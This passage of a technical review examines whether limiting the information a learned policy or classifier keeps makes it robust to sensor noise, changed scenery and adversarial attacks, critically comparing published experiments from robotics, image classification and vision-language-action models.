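Lu and colleagues covered a range of penalty values in a single training run. They began with almost no penalty and raised it gradually, because a large penalty at the start can prevent the policy from learning the task at all. This way, the policy learned which information was useful before it had to discard the rest.

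Eysenbach and colleagues instead set a budget of C bits and let the program find λ by dual descent. After each batch of experience, the program raises λ if the average charge is above C and lowers it if the charge is below. The update is

log λ ← log λ + η·(average charge − C),

where η is a small step size. They started λ at one millionth, so training again began with almost no penalty. Unlike λ, a budget in bits keeps its meaning when someone rescales the rewards.

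The designer still has to choose the budget. In tests with missing readings, Eysenbach and colleagues used 0.1 bits for one simulated robot and 3 bits for another. Training performance can show whether a policy has enough information for its task, but not which budget will make it most robust. When Lu and colleagues raised λ on a pole-balancing task, the number of unfamiliar pole lengths and push forces the policy could handle rose and then dropped sharply. They could find that peak only by testing the policy under changed conditions.

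## Learned policies under noise, missing readings and changed scenes

A formula gives the penalty's effect on a scalar linear system, but its effect on a neural network can only be found by testing. In 2020, Pacelli and Majumdar trained two policies with the same network design on each of three simulated tasks, one with the information penalty and one to minimise cost alone. They then changed the sensor or the scene and compared the results.

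### A continuous lava problem

The first task replaces the five cells of the earlier lava problem with a five-metre line that has a wall at 0 metres and lava at 5 metres. The robot starts at rest anywhere on the line and should come to rest at 3 metres. It can change its velocity at each of five steps, and hitting the wall stops it. The cost is the sum of the robot's distances from the goal, in position and velocity combined, with the final distance multiplied by 100. The training sensor's errors had a standard deviation of only 0.01.

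| Sensor error (standard deviation) | Cost, ordinary policy | Cost, penalised policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (training) | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 31.6 | 36.6 |
| 0.1 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.32 | 66.3 | 36.2 |
| 1 | 172.4 | 37.4 |

The penalty raises the nominal cost by 17%. The two policies perform about equally when the error reaches 0.1. Beyond that the ordinary policy gets worse quickly, because a robot that misjudges which side of the goal it is on can drive into the lava. The penalised policy goes to the wall and then to the goal, as in the five-cell version. It is in effect open-loop, so noise hardly affects it.

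Neither policy was close to the best possible. Under the published rules, a robot can ignore its sensor and change its velocity by −5, 0, +3, −3 and 0. This takes it to the wall from any starting point, then to the goal, where it stops. The average cost is about 14 at every noise level, less than half that of either learned policy even when the learned policy has the accurate sensor. A robot that saw its state exactly could reach the goal in two steps at a cost of about 3. For well-optimised policies, ignoring the sensor therefore raises the average cost by about 11. The measured gap of 5 reflects how well each policy happened to train more than it reflects the value of the discarded information.

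### Catching a ball from camera images

The robot cannot solve the ball-catching task without its camera. It moves along a line, receives 64 × 64-pixel colour images, and should be under the ball when it lands 25 time steps later. The cost is almost exactly 100 times the final miss in metres. Pacelli and Majumdar trained both policies in front of a red-brick wall, then added random noise to every pixel or replaced the bricks with one of seven other textures. Each figure is an average over 1,000 runs.

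| Condition | Cost, ordinary policy | Cost, penalised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8.7 | 18.6 |
| Pixel noise 0.10 | 19.1 | 19.5 |
| Pixel noise 0.15 | 46.7 | 20.1 |
| Pixel noise 0.20 | 124.6 | 21.6 |
| Pixel noise 0.25 | 187.5 | 27.1 |
| Background 1 | 182.1 | 122.7 |
| Background 2 | 214.3 | 79.9 |
| Background 3 | 138.7 | 26.6 |
| Background 4 | 95.4 | 28.1 |
| Background 5 | 82.0 | 37.0 |
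| Background 6 | 208.5 | 166.4 |
| Background 7 | 9.2 | 14.9 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of 0.25 is severe. It raises the ordinary policy's average miss from 9 cm to nearly 1.9 metres, but the penalised policy's only from 18 to 27 cm. When the camera works properly, however, the penalised policy misses by twice as much as the ordinary one.

The results for changed scenery are less clear. The penalised policy did better than the ordinary one in front of six of the seven new walls. The exception was background 7, which is reddish like the training wall and barely affected the ordinary policy. But the penalised policy's cost ranged from 15 to 166 depending on the wall, so it had not learned to ignore the wall.

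The design of the task may explain this. The ball always starts from the same place with the same velocity, so it always lands at the same spot, half a metre from the middle of the robot's starting range. Only the robot's starting position varies, over four metres. The robot therefore needs to work out its own position but doesn't need to follow the ball. The bricks in the wall look larger as the robot approaches them, so the wall may have been a useful landmark. A penalty that preserves useful information wouldn't be expected to remove information about it.

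The fixed landing point also gives a standard for judging the failures. A robot that ignored its camera and always moved half a metre would miss by one metre on average, at a cost of 100. In front of backgrounds 1 and 6, both policies did worse than that. (For background 6, the paper gives the penalised policy's miss as 0.166 metres, but the cost implies 1.66.)

The task needs very little information. By a standard bound from rate-distortion theory, a policy must keep at least 2.0 bits about the starting position over the whole run to miss by 18 cm on average, and at least 3.1 bits to miss by 8.5 cm. Discarding about one bit is enough to explain the nominal loss, although the policies may have kept much more than these minimums.

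### Grasping a mug

In the third task, a robot arm must pick up a mug using one depth image, which records the distance to each point in view. In training, the mug stood somewhere in a 10 × 10 cm square, turned by up to 45 degrees either way. The mug is nearly symmetrical, so its rotation should matter little unless the handle blocks the gripper.

| Condition | Failed grasps, ordinary policy | Failed grasps, penalised policy |
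|---|---|---|
| Training | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Any rotation | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Larger square (15 × 15 cm) | 36.7% | 35.8% |

Pacelli and Majumdar conclude that the penalised policy had discarded the rotation, which is mostly irrelevant, and kept the relevant position. The results fit that explanation, but the evidence is modest. With 1,000 trials per figure, the differences between the policies in training and in the larger square are within chance. The five-point gap for new rotations is larger than chance would usually produce. It is less certain that the ordinary policy lost more than the penalised one, because the difference between their increases, 7.5 and 3.8 points, is under two standard errors. The camera also worked normally throughout, so this task tests unfamiliar situations rather than corrupted observations.

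### The missing baseline

The ordinary policies in these tests never encountered a noisy sensor or a different wall in training. An obvious, simpler alternative to the penalty is to add noise to the readings during training, which needs no estimate of mutual information. Pacelli and Majumdar did not include a policy trained this way.

An ordinary policy trained with noise could well have done better. In the lava task, training with large sensor errors would penalise the ordinary policy for driving into the lava, and any learner could adopt the fixed plan, which has a cost of 14. In the ball task, the added noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it largely averages out over an image and over successive frames, and a network trained with it could learn to filter it. In the scalar example, too, designing for the true noise worked better than the best information limit.

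The penalty is meant for errors the designer has not foreseen, so a fair comparison should not train a policy on the same noise used in the test. A policy without the penalty could instead train with pixel noise at one level and be tested at other levels and with new walls. If the penalised policy still did better, that would support the claim that limiting information protects against unforeseen errors. Without this comparison, the 2020 results show only that a penalised policy tolerates noise better than one trained to rely on a nearly perfect sensor.

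The penalised policies also had more training. The ball catcher and mug grasper both started from the finished ordinary policy, then trained for up to 100 and 30 further rounds respectively. Some of the difference in results may come from that extra training. Training the ordinary policy for the same number of extra rounds would have shown whether it does.

### Missing readings

Eysenbach and colleagues tested Robust Predictable Control, which penalizes a policy only for information it could not predict. Their best-known figures come from tests with clean readings. With a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, their policy for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, achieved a return of 3,562. A bottleneck with a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, achieved 1,978 at the same limit, and bottlenecks with a fixed prior and no memory achieved about 530. This is strong evidence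 that predicting the next representation makes better use of a few bits, but these tests did not measure how well the policy handles corrupted readings.

The corruption test dropped each reading independently with a fixed probability, set as high as 100%. Robust Predictable Control filled each gap with its own prediction. It was compared with the recurrent bottleneck and with two methods that combined an ordinary policy with a separately trained predictive model. All four performed about equally with complete readings. As more readings went missing, Robust Predictable Control kept more of its return than the other three on both Walker and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot.

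The theory covers only part of this result. The earlier guarantee becomes empty once the missing fraction times the total information charge reaches 2 nats. For HalfCheetah, with a limit of 0.1 bits per observation, this happens when about 29% of readings are missing. For Walker, with a limit of 3 bits, it happens at about 1%, so the Walker result is almost entirely empirical.

The low information limit may not be the main cause of the improvement. Robust Predictable Control also trains the policy and its predictor together, so the policy learns to reach situations the predictor predicts well. The ordinary policies were first paired with their predictors at the test. Separating the two effects would require running the same method with a much looser limit. As in the 2020 study, none of the policies had trained with dropped readings, although dropping readings during training is as easy as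 adding noise.

The cautious driving described earlier could also help when readings go missing, because a driver who keeps well back can probably safely lose sight of the road for a moment. Eysenbach and colleagues did not test the driving policies with missing readings. They acknowledge that policies that use few bits often earn less reward on the task they trained for, and they think this limitation is probably unavoidable.

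### Videos behind the robot

Later studies of changed scenery come closer to the comparison that the 2020 experiments lack. In *DRIBO*, Fan and Li (2022) trained simulated robots in front of videos of people arranging flowers, then tested them in front of other kinds of video. They trained every method in the comparison with the flower videos, so the competing methods were also exposed to moving backgrounds.

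DRIBO compresses in an unusual way. It takes two random crops of each camera frame, y₁ and y₂, and encodes them as z₁ and z₂. The encoder then minimises

−I(z₁;z₂) + λ·D,

where D is the average divergence, taken in both directions, between the encoder's output distributions for the two crops. The first term rewards z for keeping what the crops have in common, and the second penalises anything specific to one crop. Both terms take the previous representation and action as given, so the encoder also learns how the scene changes over time.

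On tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots, DRIBO's returns were on average 25% higher than the second-best method's, and up to 51% higher. Several other methods scored well with the flower videos in the background but much lower with new videos, which is direct evidence that training with varied scenery does not always prepare a policy for new scenery.

Fan and Li also removed the compression term and left everything else unchanged. The two versions performed about equally with plain backgrounds, so compression caused no visible loss in nominal performance. The version without compression did substantially worse with video backgrounds. This is the clearest evidence among the studies here that compression itself improves robustness to changes in scenery.

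The theory behind the method doesn't fully explain its success, though. It treats whatever the two crops share as relevant, but two crops of the same frame share most of the flower video. Fan and Li expect the method to work less well with transformations such as rotation, which leave the irrelevant content in both copies, but cropping also leaves much of it in. The divergence term may help mainly by making the encoder less sensitive to small changes in the image. That would be more like lowering the gain, as in the scalar example, than selectively removing the background.

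Training on longer sequences also improved the results. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with new levels for testing, DRIBO beat IDAAC, a method with no information bottleneck, in nine games. In one game, however, IDAAC scored 23.3 and DRIBO scored 5.8. New levels change the layout as well as the scenery, so the scores reflect more than robustness to backgrounds.

In *Denoised Predictive Imagination*, Dave and Rueckert (2024) made the videos harder to ignore by using colour instead of the usual grey, removing the ground so that the video filled the background, and drawing 100 training and 100 test videos from random categories. Two of their method's four objectives reduce the information that the representation keeps about past observations, and the other two reward it for predicting the future and reconstructing the camera frame. The method scored 263 on a running task, 454 on walking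 and 658 on swinging up a pole, out of a possible 1,000. The best of nine other methods scored 122, 250 and 181.

The other three tasks provide little evidence for comparing the methods. On one, an arm that just spun round scored about as well as anything else. On another, the average score of 332 had a standard deviation of 576, because some episodes began in the solved position. Each method was trained only three times. Dave and Rueckert also tuned the weights of their own objectives by a grid search, but kept the competing methods at their published settings, which had been chosen for easier backgrounds. Two of these methods, DBC and Iso-Dreamer, scored well below their original results. The ranking may therefore depend heavily on the choice of videos.

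The frames reconstructed from the representation show a clear robot in front of a blurred background. This fits the earlier theorem about reconstructing corrupted frames, since the reconstruction is poor exactly where the irrelevant video is. When Dave and Rueckert removed the objective for predicting future representations, the background disappeared entirely, but the encoder began to produce nearly the same representation for every frame, and performance fell more than after any other removal. Without that objective, compression removed the details needed to control the robot along with the scenery.

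The method still scored 248 on running and 572 on the pole task when the background was a different random image in every frame. One image does not help to predict the next, so training a representation for prediction does little to make it keep the background. A smoothly moving video is predictable, so it is harder to separate from the robot.

### Better scores without more robustness

Higher scores under corruption do not always mean that a policy is more robust. You and Liu (2024), in *Multimodal Information Bottleneck for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Sensors*, trained walking and running robots that have a forward-facing camera and sensors for the positions and movements of their own joints. The training objective compresses the information from both sources while rewarding the representation for predicting the next one. They trained on clean readings, then added noise to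 the joint sensors or put videos in the background. Averaged over the four tasks, the scores are:

| Policy | Clean | Joint-sensor noise | Video background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 707 | 692 | 440 |
| Without the compression term | 656 | 647 | – |
| Ordinary policy | 646 | 629 | 383 |

Compression raised the score under noise by 7% and the clean score by 8%. The full method, which includes compression, kept 98% of its clean score under noise, and the version without compression kept 99%, so compression improved performance but not robustness to noise. The noise was too mild to test robustness properly, since even the ordinary policy kept 97%. Videos lowered scores far more, leaving the full method with 62% of its clean score and the ordinary policy with 59%. On a running task with hurdles, both lost about 85%. You and Liu tested the version without compression only under noise,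 so the effect of compression on robustness to videos is unknown.

The network's design gives another reason to doubt that limited information made these policies robust. The policy takes its input from the layer just before the compressed representation z, rather than from z itself, because You and Liu found that this worked better. That layer can hold any amount of information that z discards, so the penalty does not limit how much information the policy can use. The penalty still shapes the earlier layers during training, which seems to have helped the robots learn faster.

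### Changes to the robot's body

Some researchers have tested information limits by changing the robot's body instead of its observations. Eysenbach and colleagues made a four-legged robot heavier or its feet more slippery, and policies with tight information limits performed better than an ordinary one. They had to make much larger changes than earlier work did, because ordinary policies already handled the smaller ones.

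Gu and colleagues compress the last ten steps of states, actions and rewards into a representation of the hidden physics. They trained robots with body masses between 0.75 and 2 times normal and tested them between 0.5 and 2.5 times. One baseline, domain randomization, trains an ordinary policy on many randomly chosen masses. It needed two to three times as much data to reach 80% of their method's final score. All the sensors worked normally, so the result is not evidence about corrupted observations. But domain randomization is the counterpart of noise training in a sensor test, and the comparison shows that a method with a bottleneck can beat domain randomization in at least one setting.

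### The exchange rate

The 2020 results allow a direct calculation of what robustness costs. Let L be the increase in cost when observations are clean and G the saving when they are corrupted. If a fraction q of runs is corrupted, the penalised policy has the lower average cost when qG exceeds (1 − q)L, that is, when

q > L/(L + G).

| Test | Clean loss L | Saving G | Break-even share of corrupted runs |
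|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, sensor error 0.1 | 5.1 | −0.3 | none |
| Lava, sensor error 0.32 | 5.1 | 30.1 | 15% |
| Lava, sensor error 1 | 5.1 | 135.0 | 4% |
| Ball, pixel noise 0.10 | 9.9 | −0.4 | none |
| Ball, pixel noise 0.15 | 9.9 | 26.6 | 27% |
| Ball, pixel noise 0.25 | 9.9 | 160.4 | 6% |
| Ball, average of seven backgrounds | 9.9 | 64.9 | 13% |

Under mild corruption, the penalised policy does no better than the ordinary one, even when every run is corrupted. Under severe corruption, it does better on average once one run in 17 to 25 is corrupted. For a camera that fails once in a thousand runs, the ordinary policy does better on average in every row, although a designer who fears a single disaster more than many small losses might still choose the penalty.

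These shares apply only to a choice between the two policies that Pacelli and Majumdar trained. In the lava task, the fixed plan is better than both at any noise level, if it is available. Similarly, a ball-catching policy trained with noise might be better than both in the last four rows.

The later studies do not show the same trade-off. Compression caused no measurable loss of nominal performance in the mug task, in Fan and Li's test of the compression term or in You and Liu's experiments, where it improved performance. A penalty can only worsen a policy that is already optimal, but networks trained on images for a limited time are far from optimal, so an extra objective can improve their nominal performance by helping them learn. Dave and Rueckert's results look more like a trade-off between methods. Dreamer, which learns by reconstructing whole frames, did best on most tasks with plain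 backgrounds, but with video backgrounds it scored 42 on running, 68 on walking and 109 on the pole task.

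## Tests against deliberate attacks

The experiments in the last section used random noise, dropped readings and new scenery. An adversary who can alter the observations will instead search for the change that does the most damage, and a policy that withstands a lot of noise can still be easy to attack.

### Average and worst case

Mutual information is an average, but an adversary needs only one bad observation. Suppose a robot is within one metre of a mark, on its left or right, with every position x equally likely. The robot must push itself towards the mark with a force between −1 and 1, and an adversary can shift the robot's position reading by 1 cm.

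| Policy | Information kept about x | Largest change in average push from a 1 cm shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full push, based only on the side | 1 bit | 2 |
| The same, with 11% random errors | 0.5 bits | 1.56 |
| The same, with errors mostly near the mark | 0.76 bits | 0.05 |
| Gentle push of −0.1x | unlimited | 0.001 |

The amount of information a policy keeps does not determine how much harm an adversary can do. The first policy keeps only one bit, but the shift reverses its push when the robot is a few millimetres from the mark. The shift hardly affects the last policy, even though that policy, like the low-gain controller in the scalar example, keeps the position to arbitrary precision.

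The second and third policies are both exact solutions of the penalised problem, with different loss functions. If every wrong push incurs the same loss, as it might with a drop on one side, the best encoder makes errors at the same rate everywhere, so its behaviour still jumps at the mark. If the loss from a wrong push is |x|, mistakes near the mark matter little, and the best encoder reports "right" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/λ)), which is a smooth curve (the table uses λ = 0.1). So the penalty can protect against small shifts when the loss varies smoothly, as the privacy argument also implies, but not when the loss jumps.

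With images, the gap between noise and attacks is much wider. The ball catcher of Pacelli and Majumdar receives 64 × 64 colour pixels, or 12,288 numbers. Suppose an action depended on all of them with equal weight. Random changes would mostly cancel, so their typical total would be about 111 times one change (the square root of 12,288). An adversary could choose the direction of every change so that they add up to 12,288 times one change. For such a policy, an attack would be about 111 times as effective as noise of the same size, and changes of about 0.002 per pixel would match the typical effect of noise at 0.25. The ball catcher's tolerance of noise is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform under attack.

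A smooth policy, one that acts similarly on similar observations, has a worst-case guarantee. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the smoother the policy, the lower the limit on how much performance it can lose when its observations are altered.

### Attacks on a simulated Ant

Eysenbach and colleagues used Robust Predictable Control to train policies for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, then attacked those policies with projected gradient descent. This method calculates which small change would most reduce the policy's own estimate of future reward, takes a step in that direction, and repeats, keeping the total change within a size limit.

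In the first test, the adversary moved the robot itself into a slightly different state. Eysenbach and colleagues attacked each policy in 20 states from its own runs and varied the maximum size of the change. A policy limited to 0.3 bits per observation withstood large attacks better than an uncompressed one. However, each policy still received an accurate reading of its new state, so the attack was more like a shove than a sensor fault. The compressed policy may also have been in steadier positions when the attacks began.

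The second test altered only the policy's observations. At every time step, the adversary took three gradient steps of size 0.1 towards an observation that would make the policy choose a bad action. Policies that used fewer bits achieved higher returns. Eysenbach and colleagues also report that attacks on the dynamics flipped the robot over when its policy used 3 bits or more, but not when it used fewer.

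The paper investigates whether compression is a simple way to get "a modicum of robustness" and does not claim it is the best method. Neither test included a policy trained to resist attacks.

The results also depend on the quality of the attack. An attack can fail because no damaging observation exists within the size limit or because the adversary did not find one. Researchers working on image classifiers had to settle the same question about the information bottleneck.

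### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

Early results for classifiers looked promising. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) altered 30 photographs to try to make networks label them as soccer balls. The attack succeeded every time against ordinary networks. Against a network with a bottleneck, which kept only about 45 bits per image, it succeeded on 17 photographs, and the network mislabelled the other 13 as something else. The changes to the photographs were also nearly seven times as large as those for a comparable network without a bottleneck. Alemi and colleagues called this "partial" robustness.

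Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, made a stronger claim, which would have meant robustness without any loss of nominal performance. They used a tighter version of the bottleneck on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked the networks with 20 gradient steps. Many of their networks beat one that had trained on attacked images, even under the type of attack it had trained on. These networks also classified about 94 to 95% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87% for the attack-trained network.

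However, gradient attacks are known to fail on some vulnerable networks. If a network's error hardly changes around an image, or changes erratically, the gradient does not point towards a damaging image even when one is close by. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) argued that this was not happening, because attacks computed on two other networks did even less damage than attacks computed on the tested network itself. This is weak evidence, since an attack computed on one network exploits that network's weak points, and another network may have different ones. One of the two was also a bottleneck network, so its gradients may have been misleading too.

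Alemi then co-wrote *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021), which re-examined the claims. The researchers first attacked networks that recognise handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by half its range. That is enough to turn every image plain grey, so no classifier should beat the 10% accuracy of guessing. The bottleneck networks did, which meant the attack was missing images that would have fooled them. With a smaller limit on pixel changes and 40 gradient steps, accuracy fell to zero as the researchers restarted the attack from more random points.

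On CIFAR-10, some ordinary networks with no defence beat the published score of the attack-trained network under the 20-step attack, another sign that the attack was unreliable. Korshunova and colleagues then used a combination of stronger attacks. The ordinary networks' accuracy fell to zero, and the best bottleneck network classified 15.8% of images correctly. Results varied widely between training runs with different random seeds. The researchers concluded that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence and that hidden gradients had probably inflated the earlier results. It remained unclear whether a bottleneck gives any reliable advantage over no defence.

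They also built a toy problem to favour the bottleneck. The sign of one feature, which ranges from −10 to 10, always gives the correct class. A second feature, which ranges from −1 to 1, has the right sign 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only one bit, the sign of the first feature, and a shift of 1 would then change the answer in only a tenth of cases. Training did not find this robust solution, although the objective favoured it. The trained network also used the second feature, whose sign a shift of 1 can always flip.

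Korshunova and colleagues cite a related explanation from work on autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. The training objective constrains the encoder only on inputs similar to its training data, and an attacker can choose other inputs.

Later work has not overturned this conclusion. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) again reported better robustness for images, but tested it with a single-step attack and the kind of targeted attack used in 2016. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) included checks for hidden gradients, such as whether a strong attack does more damage than a weak one. However, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds noise inside the network and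 passes the usual checks, yet still owes its robustness to hidden gradients. The paper recommends attacks that average the gradient over the noise.

Current work often combines the bottleneck with adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of strong attacks, and 84% on clean images. But its student network learns to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. The "compression" term measures how well the student does this, so the result doesn't show that keeping little information makes a network robust.

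Penalising information may even increase vulnerability. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied defences, including a mutual-information penalty, meant to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces a network was trained on. The better a defence hid the faces, the more vulnerable the network became to adversarial examples, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.95). Torp and colleagues explain that the defences push networks towards features that predict the right answer but that tiny changes can disrupt. Most of the defences had not reduced a standard measure of dependence between images and internal layers, so the finding applies to training with such defences rather than to low information itself.

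### A stronger attack on the Ant

The classifier results cast doubt on the second Ant test, in which the adversary altered observations using three gradient steps. This is a weak attack, given that even 40-step attacks overestimated the robustness of the digit classifiers when they used too few starting points. Eysenbach and colleagues do not mention random restarts or averaging over the encoder's noise.

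A tighter information limit makes the encoder's noise larger relative to the signal, so a gradient calculated from one random sample of z is a poorer guide to the most damaging change. The attack could therefore get weaker as the bit rate falls, which would make compressed policies look more robust even if they weren't. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the published test cannot rule it out. Part of the benefit could also be real, since an adversary cannot predict the noise the encoder will add during operation.

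The adversary was also short-sighted, because at each step it tried to minimise an estimate of future reward that assumed accurate observations from then on. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effects of an attack on a control policy build up over time, unlike those of an attack on a classifier. An adversary that planned ahead could settle for doing little damage at first to bring the robot into a position where the next false reading makes it fall.

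A more convincing test would be to train a second network to choose the false observations, rewarding it when the robot does badly. This adversary can learn to plan ahead, and it does not need gradients from the policy it attacks because it learns by trial and error.

### Adversaries within a team

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) tested an information penalty against adversaries that learn to control one or more members of a team and choose the actions that hurt it most. These adversaries do not tamper with sensors, so the other members still receive accurate observations of what their teammates are doing.

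The method, MIR3, penalises the mutual information between the agents' actions and their histories, which contain each agent's past observations and actions. Agents that depend less on what their teammates do should be harder to mislead. Training involves no adversaries. To test the trained policy, the researchers froze it and trained an adversary against it.

The tests of MIR3 used six battles from the video game StarCraft II and a task in which ten robots must gather in one place. The StarCraft teams were given extra members, because losing one to the adversary made the original battles unwinnable. MIR3 withstood the attacks better than four methods that explicitly prepare for adversaries or worst-case disturbances, and it performed as well as the undefended methods when there was no attack. With ten small wheeled robots in a two-metre arena, MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward than the best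 competing method. In the gathering task, each training round took only 3% longer with MIR3 than with the undefended method, while the competing defences took two and a half to four and a half times as long as MIR3.

The method needed a carefully chosen λ, the weight on the penalty for keeping information. In the StarCraft battle used to tune it, raising λ to 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly improved ordinary teamwork, but both collapsed at higher values. The researchers chose 0.0005, just below the range where the method failed.

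The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. The paper proves that ordinary reward minus λ times the information is a lower bound on the sum of performance with and without an attack. When rewards are never negative and the set of actions is finite, this holds for any policy and any λ, because performance under attack cannot be negative and adding it cannot bring the sum below the ordinary reward. In that case the bound guarantees nothing about how the team will perform under attack.

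The results show that an information penalty can help agents cope with misleading behaviour by others, but they are only indirect evidence about falsified sensor readings. According to the paper, MIR3 may do worse than explicit worst-case training when there are only a few possible threats. A single robot with one vulnerable camera may be such a case.

### Attacks that remove the information

The attacks described so far leave some accurate information in the observations, which a better policy might still be able to use. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) studies attacks that leave almost none. The adversary acts during training and misleads the learner about how the world responds to its actions.

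Suppose a robot's motors are equally likely to be wired normally or crosswise. If an adversary always shows the learner the opposite wiring, a learner designed for that attack can reverse it. The adversary can prevent this by tossing a coin and showing a normal robot on heads and a crossed one on tails, whatever the true wiring is. The learner's observations are then independent of the true wiring, so even a learner designed with full knowledge of the attack can do no better than guess.

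Compressing the observations cannot restore information that is missing from them, by the data-processing inequality. This applies during operation too: if an attack makes the sensor readings independent of the state, any policy that relies on them is effectively open-loop and cannot stabilise an unstable system.

Lu, Lai and Xu use this to derive a minimum loss. They assume that each possible world has its own best policy, and that using any other policy there results in a loss of at least g. The expected loss is then at least g times the probability that the best possible guess about the world is wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower limit on that probability based on the uncertainty that remains after training. For two equally likely worlds and no information, their version gives a lower limit of 23%, which is correct but well below the true probability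 of 50%.

In an example with three states, three actions and two possible worlds, the attack made the learner lose 44.3% of the value it could otherwise have achieved, even with the best possible response. That response was a compromise policy that differed from the best policy for either world. An information penalty might still help a learner that would otherwise trust the false evidence, by making it rely on that evidence less, but it could not reduce the loss below 44.3%.

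The attack is "invincible" only if the learner has no other source of information. In the main analysis, the learner fixes its policy after training, so it cannot correct its mistake once it operates in the real world. In one experiment, the adversary randomly relabelled the states the learner observed but left the rewards unchanged. Each state-action pair had a different reward, so a learner that knew the reward table could have worked out the true states from the rewards it received.

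## Robot manipulation models with corrupted cameras

Vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots.

Researchers often compare these models on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and CALVIN. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, and the score is the percentage of successful attempts. The Spatial suite varies where the objects are, Object varies which objects appear, Goal varies what the robot should do in one fixed scene, and Long requires several steps. In CALVIN, the robot attempts chains of five tasks, and the score is the average number it completes. The standard versions of both use clean images, so to test robustness, researchers can add corruptions from a software library with 19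 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity.

### A filter between the camera and the language model

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the best-known result here that refers to the information bottleneck in *StableVLA*. They started from VLA-Adapter, a half-billion-parameter model that succeeds on about 96% of clean LIBERO attempts but only 40% at corruption severity level 5. Much of the damage appeared in the projector, the small network that converts the vision encoder's output into a form the language model can use. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found the same weak point in two LLaVA-family vision-language models, but not in the BLIP family, which uses attention at this stage.

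The vision encoder divides an image into patches and computes the same set of features for each patch. Each feature is called a channel. StableVLA compares every pair of channels across all the patches and gives each pair a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = sigmoid(temperature × similarity of the two channels).

The gates set how much each channel contributes to the filter's output. The idea is that channels describing an object vary together across the image, while sensor noise is unrelated to them and so gets a low gate.

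Fu and colleagues derive this design from the bottleneck objective of Tishby and colleagues, λ·I(f;z) − I(z;r), where f stands for the image features and r for whatever is relevant to the task. They treat each channel as a data point to be sorted into clusters. The standard solution assigns a channel to a cluster with a probability proportional to

(size of the cluster) × exp(−D/λ),

where D is the divergence between what the channel and the cluster predict about r. If all the distributions are Gaussian with the same spread, D reduces to a squared distance. If the cluster centres also have the same normalised length, only the similarity between channel and centre matters. Requiring each channel's probabilities to add up to 1 then gives a softmax, the usual formula in attention networks. Treating each pairing as a separate yes-or-no choice gives the sigmoid.

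One gap in the derivation is its assumption that r is centred on the observed channel, with almost no spread. Snow or noise that changes the channel therefore counts as relevant, and the calculation doesn't use the robot's actions. The derivation also includes a learnable threshold that could push the gate lower, but the printed formula for the adapter omits it. Two unrelated channels have a similarity of 0, so without the threshold the gate equals sigmoid(0), or one half, and would weaken noise without removing it.

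The finished model also doesn't have to pass its visual information through the filter. Fu and colleagues add the filter's output, with a weight of about 0.29, to the output of an ordinary projector, because the filter alone can lose fine detail that the robot needs. The bottleneck motivates the architecture, but the model does not limit or penalise information. Fu and colleagues describe no information term in the training objective and report no estimate of how much information z keeps.

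### StableVLA's results in simulation

The architecture improves robustness. The table gives success rates in per cent, with level 5 averaged over all corruption types. The last two columns are for OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion parameters) and π0.5 (3 billion), which are larger models that were also trained on much more robot data.

| Suite | VLA-Adapter, clean | StableVLA, clean | VLA-Adapter, level 5 | StableVLA, level 5 | OpenVLA-OFT, level 5 | π0.5, level 5 |
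|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.0 | 96.2 | 58.5 | 82.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 |
| Object | 96.8 | 98.8 | 29.3 | 70.2 | 52.8 | 76.4 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 98.0 | 47.3 | 71.9 | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Long | 94.4 | 93.6 | 26.2 | 45.3 | 40.3 | 47.7 |

StableVLA loses almost no performance on clean images, so there is no visible trade-off between nominal performance and robustness. Tai's bound is loose enough to allow this. Averaged over corruption levels 3 to 5, StableVLA's success rate is 79.1%, against 58.5% for VLA-Adapter. StableVLA was trained with only mild cropping and colour changes, not with any of these corruptions.

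The larger models often match or beat StableVLA. At severity level 5, π0.5 leads on the Object and Long suites. Across levels 3 to 5, one of the two larger models leads in seven of the twelve combinations of suite and severity. StableVLA comes close to their performance at a fraction of their size.

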